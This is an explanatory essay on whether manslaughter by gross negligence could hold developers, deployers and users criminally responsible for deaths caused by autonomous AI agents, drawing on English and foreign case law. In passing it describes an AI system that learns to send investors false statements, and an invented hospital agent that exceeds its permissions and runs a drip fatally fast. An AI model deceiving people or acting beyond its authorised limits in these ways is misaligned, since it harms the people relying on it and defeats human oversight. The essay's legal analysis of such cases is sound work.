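# Gross negligence and manslaughter as models for holding people responsible for harm done by autonomous AI

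## What do gross negligence and manslaughter mean, and why apply them to AI?

Manslaughter is an unlawful killing that does not amount to murder. One branch covers people who cause a death without meaning to kill anyone, such as a doctor who overlooks an infection that any competent colleague would have caught, or a foreman who sends a crew into an unpropped trench. Usually the family can claim money and the matter ends there. But a jury can convict if the carelessness was bad enough, and carelessness of that degree is called gross negligence.

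Legal scholars and law reformers have begun to ask how far this kind of criminal law could apply to the people behind AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, with limited human supervision. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a train ticket from Paris to London, where a chatbot would only name the best train. Such software can also change a prescription or shut a valve, and it can do so wrongly without anyone intending it.

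### The ladder of fault

Criminal lawyers call the mental or fault element of an offence its mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"), and they rank its forms by blameworthiness. The neatest ranking is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on. English lawyers use slightly different words for much the same levels. The examples that follow illustrate each level with a man who owns a car with bad brakes. In each example, the car kills a pedestrian.

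Intention is the highest level of fault. For example, a man lets a car roll down a hill at a rival because he wants the rival dead. Knowledge is one level below. In this case, he rolls the car into a crowded market street to wreck it for the insurance money. He would rather nobody got hurt, but he knows that a death is practically certain.

Recklessness comes next. It means being aware of an unjustified risk and taking it anyway, as when a mechanic tells a driver that his brakes are failing and he drives to work hoping they will hold. Gross negligence doesn't require that awareness. It is carelessness so far below the reasonable standard that a court can punish it. The driver is grossly negligent if nobody has warned him and the danger has never crossed his mind, even though for weeks the pedal has sunk to the floor and the dashboard warning light has been on. Ordinary negligence is a smaller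 lapse of the same kind, such as being a month late for a service that a careful owner would have booked, when the brakes have shown no sign of trouble.

Under strict liability, the lowest step, the prosecution need not prove any fault. Suppose a driver's brakes fail the day after a garage checked them, because of a flaw that no inspection would have found. If a statute simply forbids driving with defective brakes, the driver has broken it.

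The important division among these levels of fault is between recklessness and gross negligence. For recklessness and anything more serious, a court has to work out what the driver was thinking. For gross negligence and anything less serious, it compares what he did with what a reasonable person would have done, and his own limitations do little to excuse him. *Negligence in criminal liability*, an e-lawresources guide for law students, cites a 1938 case in which the court held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one.

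American "criminal negligence" is close to what English lawyers call gross negligence. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person acts "negligently" only if failing to notice the risk was a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, so everyday carelessness falls below the Code's lowest level of fault. Where a statute does not specify a level of fault, the Code requires at least recklessness. Crimes of carelessness are therefore exceptions, and legislators have mostly created them where lives are at stake. English road law goes further than most English criminal law by making it an offence to cause death by careless driving.

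Murder is among the most serious crimes, and in England and Wales it requires an intent to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, meaning really serious injury. *Homicide*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for its lawyers, classifies an unlawful killing without that intent as manslaughter. One type of manslaughter involves an unlawful and dangerous act, such as a punch that turns out to be fatal, and the other involves gross negligence. Many other countries have a similar offence under a name such as culpable or negligent homicide.

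### Criminal and civil liability

If the driver with the screeching brakes kills someone, the victim's family can bring a civil claim against him for compensation. Separately, the state can prosecute him in order to punish him.

England's Lord Chief Justice explained the difference between civil and criminal negligence in 1925, in the case of a doctor accused of manslaughter over his treatment of a woman in childbirth. According to his guidance, reproduced in e-lawresources' *R v Bateman*, a defendant in a civil claim who falls short of reasonable care owes an amount that depends on the damage, not on how far he fell short. In a criminal court, the degree of negligence is decisive, and it must go "beyond a mere matter of compensation between subjects". A momentary slip that disables a surgeon for life can therefore lead to very large damages without leading to a prosecution.

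The standard of proof differs too. A civil claimant must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, while a criminal court must be sure of guilt or, in the older phrase, satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. The Open University's *Different levels of proof* explains that the criminal standard is higher because the parties are unequal. A prosecutor has the resources of the state, and the defendant is usually an individual whose liberty is at risk. That reasoning fits a doctor on trial better than it fits a large technology company, but the same standard applies to both.

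A defendant who loses a civil case pays damages, often through an insurer. One convicted of a crime gets a criminal record and may go to prison. In 2003 a jury convicted two junior hospital doctors of manslaughter after Sean Phillips, a healthy man of 31, died of an infection that followed a routine knee operation. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Misra & Anor, R v* (2004), both doctors said that they had acted in good faith and had not realised how ill he was. The trial judge had told the jurors that a breach of duty could make someone liable for damages, but that for manslaughter they had to be sure of "something much more, and much more serious". Each doctor received an 18-month prison sentence, suspended for two years.

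Gross misconduct, despite the similar name, is mainly an employment law term for behaviour serious enough for an employer to dismiss someone without notice. *Step 1*, a guide to disciplinary procedures from Acas, the British public body that advises on disputes at work, lists fraud, physical violence and gross negligence as examples. Some of these are also crimes, but courts try them as specific offences, not as gross misconduct. An AI company could sack an engineer for skipping safety tests, but the engineer would be criminally liable only if the same conduct also met the definition of an offence.

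### Why AI agents are hard to fit in

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, notes in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Krook adds that an agent has no mind in the legal sense, and so no mens rea. Legislators could give AI systems legal personality, as they have done for companies and, in New Zealand, a river. But the Law Commission warns that developers might then use the AI system as a "liability shield". Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, considers the whole discussion premature, because blame and punishment require judgement and free will.

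That leaves the people and companies behind the agent. Someone who deliberately uses an AI system to kill can be charged with murder, much as if they had used a knife. Sachoulidou points out, though, that a user who cannot tell what the system will do may not have been certain enough of the result to have intended it. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for harm that nobody wanted. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors with no human checking the messages. The system learns that false statements win more business and starts to produce them. Under English law it is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly to attract investors. The staff did not know about the false statements, and if they never foresaw the risk, or reasonably thought it remote, they were not reckless either. There may then be no offence, even though the system sent investors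 false statements and they signed.

Andreas Matthias gave this kind of problem its current name in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose differently. He argued that an ordinary machine's operating manual determines who has control. The operator is responsible for the results when the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is to blame.

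A machine that learns from experience upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a robot pet that experiments with how it walks, finds that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. The maker of a machine that learns by trial and error cannot remove every mistake in advance, because the machine learns by making mistakes. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or find a way to deal with harms for which nobody can justly be blamed.

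The difficulty arises even when an agent does not keep learning after its release. Engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and the Law Commission notes that even experts struggle to explain its outputs.

Matthias also gave the example of a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor. He conceded in a footnote, however, that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of their dangers. If so, the gap is narrower than it first appears, because somebody controlled whether to sell the lift, and with what tests and warnings, even though nobody controlled its decision. Courts examine those choices in negligence cases. The Law Commission makes a similar point about a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. In a civil claim, the exact mechanism need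 not have been foreseeable, and it is foreseeable enough that a robot sharing rooms with an infant might hurt the child somehow. The maker may still escape liability by showing that it took every reasonable precaution. Manslaughter requires much more, including a serious and obvious risk of death.

The second difficulty is the "many hands" problem, an older idea from business ethics. When something goes badly wrong in an organisation, so many people may have contributed that no individual is clearly responsible. In the Law Commission's example, a healthcare provider commissions an AI system for medical diagnosis from a contractor. The contractor adapts a third company's general-purpose model using data prepared by a fourth, and a fifth may write the surrounding software. If the system then misses a tumour, the provider may have used it exactly as intended, while the firm that prepared the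 data had great influence over the result but no contact with patients.

A responsibility gap arises when nobody had enough control over what happened, whereas the problem of many hands arises when several people had some control but it is hard to find the mistake that mattered and prove who made it. AI agents can create both problems at once. Sachoulidou observes that prosecutors have long faced complicated decision-making inside large companies, and that the unpredictability of AI systems makes this harder to deal with because it blurs the line between foreseeable and unforeseeable chains of events.

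### Why manslaughter attracts attention

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that existing rules on contract, negligence and defective products can deal with most AI harm without a special regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). The statement covers only private law, so a bereaved family could use it to work out whom to sue, but it doesn't address whether anyone should be punished.

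Manslaughter by gross negligence is an obvious place to look for an answer, because the prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant intended harm or even noticed the danger. The CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* describes the offence as a death resulting from a grossly negligent "though otherwise lawful" act or omission, so it can cover building or running an AI agent, which is in general lawful. Jurors compare the defendant with a competent person in the same role, so they could in principle try a software engineer as they now try doctors and electricians, without waiting for a statute that mentions AI. A guilty verdict is also a public finding that somebody behaved disgracefully, whereas a company can pay damages without admitting anything.

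The threshold is also high enough to exclude honest mistakes. Under the CPS guidance, conduct must be "truly exceptionally bad", which should reassure a developer who tested carefully and was unlucky.

Sachoulidou expects negligence offences to account for most criminal cases involving AI systems, but does not think they can close the whole gap in responsibility. Where a system's own learning made the harm unforeseeable, convicting the nearest human would use that person as a means of avoiding impunity, and Sachoulidou would rather accept that nobody is guilty. The Law Commission likewise points out that there is already plenty of harm, without any AI involved, for which nobody is legally responsible. Both are right that a gap is not in itself an injustice. It becomes one when somebody was badly careless and the law provides no way to hold them responsible, and manslaughter is the natural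 model for such cases.

The possible defendants are the developer, the deployer and the user. The developer is the company or person that trains or builds the AI system, and usually sets its built-in safeguards and standing instructions. The deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, puts the system to use and decides what it may access or change and who monitors it. The user gives it day-to-day instructions or relies on its output. A developer might release an agent after ignoring alarming test results, a deployer might give it powers nobody had tested it with, and a user might approve a plainly dangerous action. One company can be both developer and deployer. If the defendant is a company, the court also needs a rule for deciding whose acts and state of mind count as the company's.

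## What must a prosecutor prove to convict someone of manslaughter by gross negligence?

An English prosecutor would have to prove the same things against a developer, a deployer or a user as against a doctor or a builder. No Act of Parliament defines them. Judges built up the offence case by case, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The Court of Appeal gave the current list in *R v Broughton* (2020), an appeal about a death at a music festival. 2 Hare Court (2020), a London barristers' chambers, reproduces its six elements, which in plainer words are these:

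1. The defendant already owed the victim a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them.
2. The defendant negligently broke that duty.
3. When the defendant broke the duty, somebody's life was already in serious and obvious danger.
4. A reasonable person could have foreseen, at that time, that the breach gave rise to such a risk.
5. The breach caused the death, or contributed to it more than minimally.
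6. The breach was so exceptionally bad that it calls for criminal punishment.

The jury must be sure of all six elements. In *Causing Death by Failing to Seek Medical Help*, Storey (2021) objects that the court had listed only five three years earlier, and reached six by splitting the requirement of a foreseeable risk into two. He is right that a risk must exist before anyone can foresee it, and in practice courts examine the two requirements together.

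### Duty and breach

English law imposes no general duty to look after strangers. A failure to act can be manslaughter only if the defendant already owed the victim a duty of care, as doctors do to their patients and employers to their staff. For relationships that no court has considered, the Crown Prosecution Service refers its lawyers to a civil law test of whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties were closely enough connected, and whether it would be fair to impose a duty.

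People can also acquire a duty by creating a danger. In *R v Evans* (2009), Gemma Evans had supplied heroin to her half-sister, Carly Townsend, and did not call for help when the drug made Townsend ill. The court held that someone who helps create a situation that they know, or ought to know, has become life-threatening must normally take reasonable steps to save the other person. The duty can exist even if both of them were breaking the law at the time. *A sad case of manslaughter* (Monaghan, 2025) discusses a recent appeal of that kind, *R v Bah* (2024).

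Breach is judged by the standard of ordinary negligence. To prove that a doctor breached the duty, the prosecution must show that no responsible body of doctors would have accepted the treatment. It is not enough that some doctors would have condemned it. Trainees, like learner drivers, get no allowance for inexperience at this stage, but someone with unusual expertise must use it.

### A serious and obvious risk of death

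The risk must be one of death. The Court of Appeal took this view in *Misra*, the appeal of the two junior doctors whose patient died after a knee operation. *Blackstone's Criminal Practice*, a standard handbook, had suggested that a risk of grievous bodily harm should be enough, which would bring manslaughter closer to murder. The court agreed instead with Professor Sir John Smith, a leading criminal lawyer, who thought that an offence of killing by carelessness should be narrower than that. A defendant who carelessly exposes someone to the risk of a broken back, and kills them, is not guilty of this offence unless death was also an obvious risk.

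A "serious" risk of death is more than a remote possibility, so a doctor does not expose a patient to one merely by being unable to rule out a very rare condition. An "obvious" risk is one that is clear at the time, without further investigation. This requirement decided the case of Honey Rose.

On 15 February 2012, Rose, an optometrist at Boots in Ipswich, gave seven-year-old Vincent Barker a routine eye test. An assistant had just photographed the backs of his eyes, and the images showed a swollen optic nerve, for which any competent optometrist would have referred him urgently to a hospital. Rose recorded nothing of concern and set his next appointment for a year later. In July he fell ill at school and died that evening from a build-up of fluid on the brain. According to the Court of Appeal's *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017), surgeons could have treated him successfully at any time before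 that day. A jury convicted Rose of manslaughter for failing to examine the inside of his eyes properly, which optometrists have a statutory duty to do. The judge gave her a suspended two-year sentence with 200 hours of unpaid work.

The appeal court ruled that the jury could not take into account what Rose would have known if she had done the examination properly. Jurors must judge the risk "objectively and prospectively as at the moment of breach", according to the digest *Rose v Regina*. Vincent had had a few headaches over Christmas, which had gone, and nothing else that Rose knew about him pointed to a mortal danger. The judges also worried that, under the opposite rule, any professional who left out a routine eye or blood test could be guilty of manslaughter if the test would have revealed a fatal condition. They quashed the conviction, and the prosecution tried and failed to take the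 case to the Supreme Court, according to *Acquittal stands for Honey Rose* (2017), a report from the AOP, the optometrists' professional association.

The ruling has the awkward result that an optometrist who looks at the photograph and does nothing is in more danger of conviction than one who never looks at it. Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, reads the case as subtly changing the law to require that the risk actually was obvious, not just that it ought to have been. The test is still objective in the sense that a defendant who had the warning signs in front of him can't defend himself by saying he failed to understand them. But the jury can't consider facts he would have learned only by doing his job. This is a large concession to defendants in any trade where danger shows up mainly in testing, including software.

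The CPS stresses that a failure to check can still be manslaughter if there were other clear warnings. If the warning never reached the defendant, a prosecution is likely to fail. The court restated the *Rose* rule in 2018, in *Winterton v Regina*. A year later it heard the appeal of Mohammed Abdul Kuddus, who ran a takeaway. A customer who had mentioned mild allergies when ordering through a third-party website died of an allergic reaction to the meal. There was no evidence that her note had reached Kuddus himself, and the court quashed his conviction.

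Gillespie (2017), a barrister, considered what *Rose* would mean for health and safety prosecutions. A later trial concerned a workman who fell from Eastbourne pier during repairs in August 2014 and died. Prosecutors charged a director and the site manager, arguing that a 30-metre fall is obviously likely to kill. Adams (2021), in *R v Hawkins, Dixon & MPM North West Ltd*, explains why the judge stopped the manslaughter case before the defence had to answer it. The test was whether a fatal fall was an obvious risk at the time of each man's alleged failure. Someone who writes a risk assessment in the spring, and has no reason to think that colleagues will ignore its precautions, has not necessarily created an obvious risk of death by the summer. Adams was one of the defence barristers, but the reasoning follows directly from *Rose*.

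### Did the breach cause the death?

The breach need not be the only cause of death, or even the main one. But when the defendant is accused of failing to get help, the prosecution must prove what would have happened if the defendant had got it.

In September 2017 Ceon Broughton gave his girlfriend, Louella Fletcher-Michie, a psychedelic drug called 2C-P at the Bestival festival in Dorset. She reacted badly in nearby woods, about 400 metres from the medical tent. Storey reports that over the next few hours Broughton photographed and filmed her as she got worse. Her mother told him by telephone at about 6.45 pm to take her to the tent, but he didn't. He asked a friend to send medics but could not explain where he was, and they went to the wrong wood. She was probably dead by 11.25 pm.

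A jury convicted Broughton of manslaughter. The only expert who gave evidence on causation put the woman's chance of survival at 90% if she had received medical help at 9.10 pm. On appeal, the prosecution argued that it only had to prove that Broughton had deprived her of a substantial chance of living, and warned that a stricter rule would make many cases impossible to prosecute. The court held that jurors had to be sure she would have lived, and that a 90% chance left a realistic possibility that she would have died anyway. In a passage quoted in Hancox's *Causation in Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, the judges compared this with an operation that carries a 10% risk of death, where patient and surgeon could both call the chances very good but neither could be sure the patient would survive. The court therefore found the conviction unsafe and said the trial judge should have stopped the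 case.

Storey thinks the court in *Broughton* got this wrong. The Victorian case it relied on asked whether neglect had shortened the victim's life, and he argues that this differs from asking whether treatment would have saved it. He adds that defence lawyers can now speculate endlessly about how a rescue might have gone wrong. Rasiah (2024), in *Causation in homicide*, points to an inconsistency with *Misra*. An expert in that trial also said there was a very high chance of survival. Under cross-examination he would put it no higher than the balance of probabilities, although he later said he was as certain as one could be if treatment had started by noon on the Saturday. The judges in *Misra* called causation a matter entirely for the jury. The *Broughton* court distinguished the two cases because its own jury had nothing to go on except a single expert.

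Rasiah also draws a contrast with *Wilson* (2019), in which an uninsured driver doing 40 mph in a 30 mph zone killed a pedestrian who had run into the road. The risk of death at 40 mph was at least four times the risk at 30 mph, but a collision at the lower speed could also have been fatal. The court upheld the conviction because the driving had significantly increased the risk. But that was a statutory driving offence, and Wilson's car had hit the victim. With a pure failure to help, the only link between the defendant and the death is the claim that help would have worked. If jurors must be sure of that claim, it is hard to see how they could be when the victim had a one in ten chance of dying anyway, so *Broughton* seems right on the evidence, even if the result is unattractive.

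These cases are harder still because the prosecution has to identify a moment when the danger was already obvious and rescue would still certainly have worked. Broughton's lawyers argued at trial that there was no such moment, because the woman's survival was in doubt by the time the risk of death was clear. Figures that Rasiah quotes from the trial of David Sellu, a surgeon whose patient died of a perforated bowel, show how quickly the chance to save someone can pass. One expert estimated the patient's risk of death at 2.6% one morning, about 9% in the early hours of the next day and 15% later that morning. By mid-afternoon he was more likely to die than to survive.

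### How bad is bad enough?

Finally, the prosecutor must prove that the negligence was gross. The leading case is *Regina v Adomako* (1994). In 1987 John Adomako was the anaesthetist for the latter part of an eye operation when a tube carrying oxygen to the patient came loose. According to Hodder Education's *R v Adomako 1994*, he failed to notice for six minutes, by which time the patient's heart had stopped. A jury convicted him and he received a suspended six-month sentence.

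Adomako accepted that he had been negligent, but his lawyers argued in the House of Lords, then the highest court, that manslaughter should require recklessness. The judges rejected this argument, which would have meant a new test for every unintended killing. Lord Mackay, who gave the only speech, said that jurors should consider how far the defendant had fallen below the proper standard, given the risk of death, and decide whether his conduct was bad enough to be criminal. He thought it unwise to give more detailed instructions because the circumstances of these cases vary so much.

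The prosecution doesn't have to prove what was in the defendant's mind, although evidence about it can help either side. Two other doctors, Prentice and Sullman, won their appeals at an earlier stage of the same litigation because the trial judge's directions had kept the jury from considering their excuses. Prentice was inexperienced, reluctant to give the treatment and unaware that it was likely to kill. A defendant who knew of the danger and carried on is in a much worse position. The CPS tells its lawyers to look for people who overrode a safety system that was known to work, ignored colleagues' warnings or committed a series of serious breaches. Prosecutors cannot add together the lesser faults of several people to make one gross breach, a restriction that also shapes the law on corporate guilt.

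Judges must explain the threshold for gross negligence carefully. In 2016 the Court of Appeal quashed Sellu's conviction partly because the trial judge had not explained to jurors how to distinguish a very serious mistake from conduct that was truly exceptionally bad. Experts can say how the defendant fell short, but the jury decides whether the negligence was gross. At the Eastbourne pier trial, the judge barred the prosecution's expert from calling the failings gross, because the expert had not said what test she was applying.

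Critics have long complained that the test is circular. The judge tells jurors that the defendant committed a crime if his negligence was gross, and that negligence is gross if it is bad enough to be a crime. Lord Mackay admitted an element of circularity but did not think it made the test incorrect.

In *Misra*, the doctors' barrister, Michael Gledhill, based the complaint on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires the law to define crimes clearly enough for people to know in advance what they must not do. He argued that nobody can know this if each jury decides for itself what counts as a crime. He added that juries give no reasons, so a convicted doctor never learns why the jury considered the negligence criminal.

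The Court of Appeal conceded that the first argument would be compelling if jurors had to decide both whether the negligence was gross and whether it was a crime. In its view, they decide only whether it was gross, which is a question of fact, and guilt follows if the other elements are present. Judges mention criminality to stop jurors from convicting someone of mere carelessness. The court compared the task with deciding whether a defendant was dishonest or used reasonable force in self-defence, which juries do all the time. It also found that, although jurors give no reasons, the charges and the judge's directions made the basis of the verdict clear enough.

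This answers the objection that the test is circular better than the objection that it is vague. The court accepted that a lawyer could explain the principle to a client but could not say how a jury would judge the facts. Surgeons can at least get guidance from a long record of trials and settled professional standards, which newer occupations lack.

### Other countries

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, treats a reckless killing as manslaughter and a negligent one as the lesser crime of negligent homicide (Article 210, reproduced in H2O's *Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*). The Code's test for whether a defendant should have noticed a risk takes into account the circumstances known to him, so a defendant could make an argument like Honey Rose's. According to the publisher's foreword, the Code influenced 34 state codes, some of them only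 slightly.

Canada punishes "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's lives or safety. Despite that wording, the test is how far the defendant fell below reasonable conduct. *Criminal Negligence*, a guide by the law firm Mass Tsang, describes the threshold as a marked and substantial departure. If someone dies, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment, as DriveSmartBC's *When Does a Driving Error Causing Death Become a Criminal Offence?* explains.

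A prosecutor must prove more in Scotland than in England. In *Transco v HM Advocate* (2003), Scotland's High Court treated culpable homicide by a lawful act as requiring a blameworthy state of mind, a complete disregard for the danger. In India, "culpable homicide" instead covers killing with intent or with knowledge that death is likely. Careless killing falls under section 106(1) of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that took effect in 2024. The section mentions only a "rash or negligent act", but India's Supreme Court, interpreting the same words in the previous code, held in *Jacob Mathew* (2005) that the negligence must be gross.

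Under the main European civil-law codes, ordinary negligence can be enough for a conviction. Section 222 of the German criminal code punishes anyone who causes a death by negligence, without requiring that the negligence be gross, and article 589 of the Italian code is similar. Under articles 121-3 and 221-6 of the French criminal code, a person who directly causes a death can also be convicted for ordinary negligence. An individual who only helped to create the situation that led to the death, or failed to prevent it, can be convicted only if he deliberately broke a specific safety rule or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave risk he could not have been unaware of. This stricter requirement does not apply to companies.

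| Country or code | Fault required | Maximum prison term | Can a company be charged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, common law | Gross negligence, with a serious and obvious risk of death | Life | Only with the separate offence of corporate manslaughter |
| US *Model Penal Code*, 210.3 (manslaughter) | Recklessness | 10 years (ordinary term) | Yes |
| US *Model Penal Code*, 210.4 (negligent homicide) | Negligence that is a gross deviation from reasonable care | 5 years (ordinary term) | Yes |
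| Canada, sections 219 and 220 | Marked and substantial departure from reasonable conduct | Life | Yes |
| Scotland, culpable homicide by a lawful act | Complete disregard for danger | Life | Yes, and with the separate offence of corporate homicide |
| India, section 106(1) | Rashness or gross negligence | 5 years, or 2 for a doctor carrying out a medical procedure | Yes |
| Germany, section 222 | Ordinary negligence | 5 years | No, but authorities can impose regulatory fines |
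| France, articles 121-3 and 221-6 | Ordinary negligence, or a more serious fault for individuals who cause death indirectly | 3 years, or 5 for a clearly deliberate breach of a specific safety rule | Yes |
| Italy, article 589 | Ordinary negligence | 5 years, or 7 for a breach of workplace safety rules; more if several people die | Only for deaths caused by breaches of workplace safety rules |

Adomako admitted negligence but disputed that it was bad enough to be manslaughter. In Germany or Italy, where the threshold is lower, that admission would have settled most of the case against him, and the degree of his carelessness would have affected mainly the sentence. The maximum terms there are much shorter than the life sentence available in England or Canada.

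It would have helped the prosecution of Broughton less. When someone is accused of failing to act, German courts also require proof, to a probability bordering on certainty, that acting would have prevented the death. A German prosecutor whose only expert put the chance of survival at 90% could have the same difficulty proving the case.

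## Where does the manslaughter test strain when an autonomous agent causes the death?

An invented case illustrates how the six elements would apply to software. A hospital in England buys an AI agent to schedule its drug infusions, which deliver medicine into a vein over minutes or hours. The agent allocates pumps and start times. Its instructions forbid it to change the infusion speed a doctor has prescribed, but its account on the hospital's system makes it technically possible.

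Before release, an engineer at the developer ran 200 trials, and the agent exceeded its permissions in six of them. Four times it took a pump from a ward it wasn't authorized to take from, and twice it changed a drip's speed. The engineer reported the results and proposed a lock to stop the agent from changing drip speeds. The developer's product director postponed the lock until the next version because a nurse would have to approve every action anyway. The developer described the six failures in the manual and told hospitals to leave the approval step on.

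The nurses found it slow, and the hospital's operations manager, who had read the manual, switched it off to save time. Nine days later a patient was receiving potassium, which is safe over four hours but can stop the heart if given too fast. Because someone else needed the pump, the agent ran the drip through in 20 minutes, twelve times the prescribed speed, and the patient died.

In England an organisation can be guilty only of the separate offence of corporate manslaughter, so the possible defendants here are the director who approved the release, the manager who switched off approval, and the engineer. The case could easily become a "negligence failure". Giannini and Kwik (2023) use this term in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, mainly of self-driving cars, for situations where the usual components of negligence (awareness, foreseeability and risk-taking) do not lead to anyone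 who can be held liable.

### Who owed the patient a duty?

The hospital plainly owed its patient a duty of care. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement on AI and private law discusses "non-delegable" duties, which an organisation keeps even when it hands the work to someone else. Lawyers usually treat a hospital's duty to its patients as non-delegable, so the hospital could not escape a civil claim by saying that it had left the drips to the agent. To convict the manager of manslaughter, however, a jury would need to find that she personally owed a duty. The prosecution would argue that she did, because she had taken charge of a system on which patients' lives depended.

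The director and the engineer never dealt with the patient, so a court would have to decide whether their connection to the patient was close enough. They knew the agent would run drips for hospital patients, which helps the prosecution. If the developer had built the agent on another company's general-purpose model, that company's connection to the patient would be more distant. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the Taskforce thinks developers of such models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream.

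That view is about civil claims, but it matters here because negligence in manslaughter closely follows civil negligence. The Court of Appeal said so in its July judgment in *Hongchi Xiao v R* (2026). Xiao taught slapping and stretching as a cure for illness. Danielle Carr-Gomm, a 71-year-old diabetic, stopped taking her insulin at one of his workshops in Wiltshire and died. She had signed a form releasing him from "any liability, duty or responsibility". The court held that nobody can use a contract or notice to exclude liability for negligently causing a death, in civil or criminal law, and upheld his conviction. Terms of sale that made hospitals accept all responsibility would therefore not protect a developer from a manslaughter charge.

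### What counts as reasonable care?

Perhaps the director was negligent simply because he released an agent that nobody could fully predict. The maker of a learning machine might say that it acted on its own, while a prosecutor might reply that a maker who knows such machines are unpredictable can foresee any harm they do. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) consider both arguments in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, and they reject the maker's excuse by comparing the maker to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. The manager cannot defend himself by saying that tigers are wild, because their wildness is the reason for the cage.

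They don't accept the prosecutor's answer either, since it would make manufacturers liable however careful they had been. They think it could be enough for manufacturers to use the best available knowledge and technology when building, testing and monitoring the machine. Society would then bear the remaining risk. They would demand more from the maker of a robot toy than from the maker of a self-driving car that might save lives.

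This compromise suits the hospital case better than the tiger comparison does, because a loose tiger benefits nobody, whereas a scheduling agent may prevent mistakes that tired staff would make. Whether an agent that exceeds its permissions in 3% of trials is too dangerous to release depends on what it can do when it misbehaves and what would stop it. The weakest part of the director's defence is the lack of a lock, which would have protected patients from a change of speed without anyone having to predict or understand the agent's behaviour.

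The duty may also continue after the sale. Gless and colleagues explain that German producers must monitor complaints, issue warnings and, if necessary, recall a product. They add that producers who fail to do so may be criminally liable. American courts, however, have repeatedly refused to make manufacturers update products they have already sold. If the hospital's software reported its settings to the developer, the developer's staff had nine days to notice that approval was off.

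To decide what a competent developer would have done, jurors would rely on expert witnesses, who would look for an accepted practice. Several large AI developers have published safety frameworks setting out what they will test for and which results would delay a release. These frameworks are an obvious source but a poor one to use alone, because each company writes its own and could lower the standard for itself by promising less. They also concentrate on catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so they would be little help in a case about the speed of a drip.

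Following an industry's custom does not prove that someone was careful either. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an appeal court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. English judges can also reject a common practice that makes no sense. A published framework therefore helps the prosecution more than the defence, because a company can hardly call its own rule unreasonable after breaking it, and may still have been careless even if it followed the rule.

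Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts should treat the agent's safety architecture, meaning the limits and checks built into it, as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. One advantage is that an expert can inspect it. Regulators and professional bodies are likely to set more specific standards. The NHS, for example, has one clinical risk standard for manufacturers of health software and another for the organisations that use it. What counts as reasonable will also change as the technology spreads. Legal IT Insider reports the Taskforce's view that professionals may be negligent if they use AI badly or fail to use it when a competent colleague would have.

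The manager is clearly in breach, because she removed a safeguard that the developer had told her to keep. The director is arguably in breach over the lock. The charge against the engineer fails at this point, because the engineer found a fault, reported it and proposed a remedy, as a competent colleague would. It would be different if the engineer had left the two altered drips out of the report.

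### Was the danger serious and obvious?

Giannini and Kwik compare someone who drives a car with defective brakes with the owner of a self-driving car that kills a family after a reflection from a rooftop causes it to make an error. The driver can picture the accident, but the owner may know only that software sometimes fails. A defendant might have foreseen that this family would die, that the car might hit a pedestrian, or merely that something might go wrong. That last, vague awareness can't be enough, because every machine fails occasionally, and people would then be liable for any accident involving one. Legal systems differ on how much more they require.

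English manslaughter requires a risk of death, so what the agent did in the six failed trials matters. It twice changed the speed of a drip, and people who work with infusions know how dangerous that can be. If it had only borrowed pumps from other wards, the director would have known that it sometimes disobeyed, but not that it might kill.

Two trials out of 200 is 1%, so a hospital that runs 100 drips a day would have about one altered drip a day at the same rate. Most altered drips would do no harm, and a real ward may differ from a test. Each patient's risk of death was therefore well below 1%, which a court might not call serious, but a death somewhere in the hospital was likely sooner or later. Most of the leading cases concern one victim and one defendant's mistake, so they give little guidance on which of these risks jurors should consider.

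Jurors must judge the risk at the moment of the breach, which also favours the director over the manager. When the director approved the release, he expected a nurse to check every action. Like the defendants in the Eastbourne pier trial, he had no reason to think that anyone would ignore the precaution. When the manager switched off nurse approval, no check remained between a known fault and a patient. The case against the director would be stronger if he had known that hospitals usually switched it off.

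Both might argue that nobody can foresee what such a system will do. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that the Taskforce's draft defined AI as autonomous technology, meaning that its outputs are unpredictable, its reasoning is opaque and its users have limited control over it. Giannini and Kwik think that a defendant could cite this opacity to claim that foresight was impossible. But they point out that a driver doesn't need to study hydraulics to know that bad brakes are dangerous. Similarly, the manager didn't need to understand a neural network to learn from the manual that the system sometimes altered drips.

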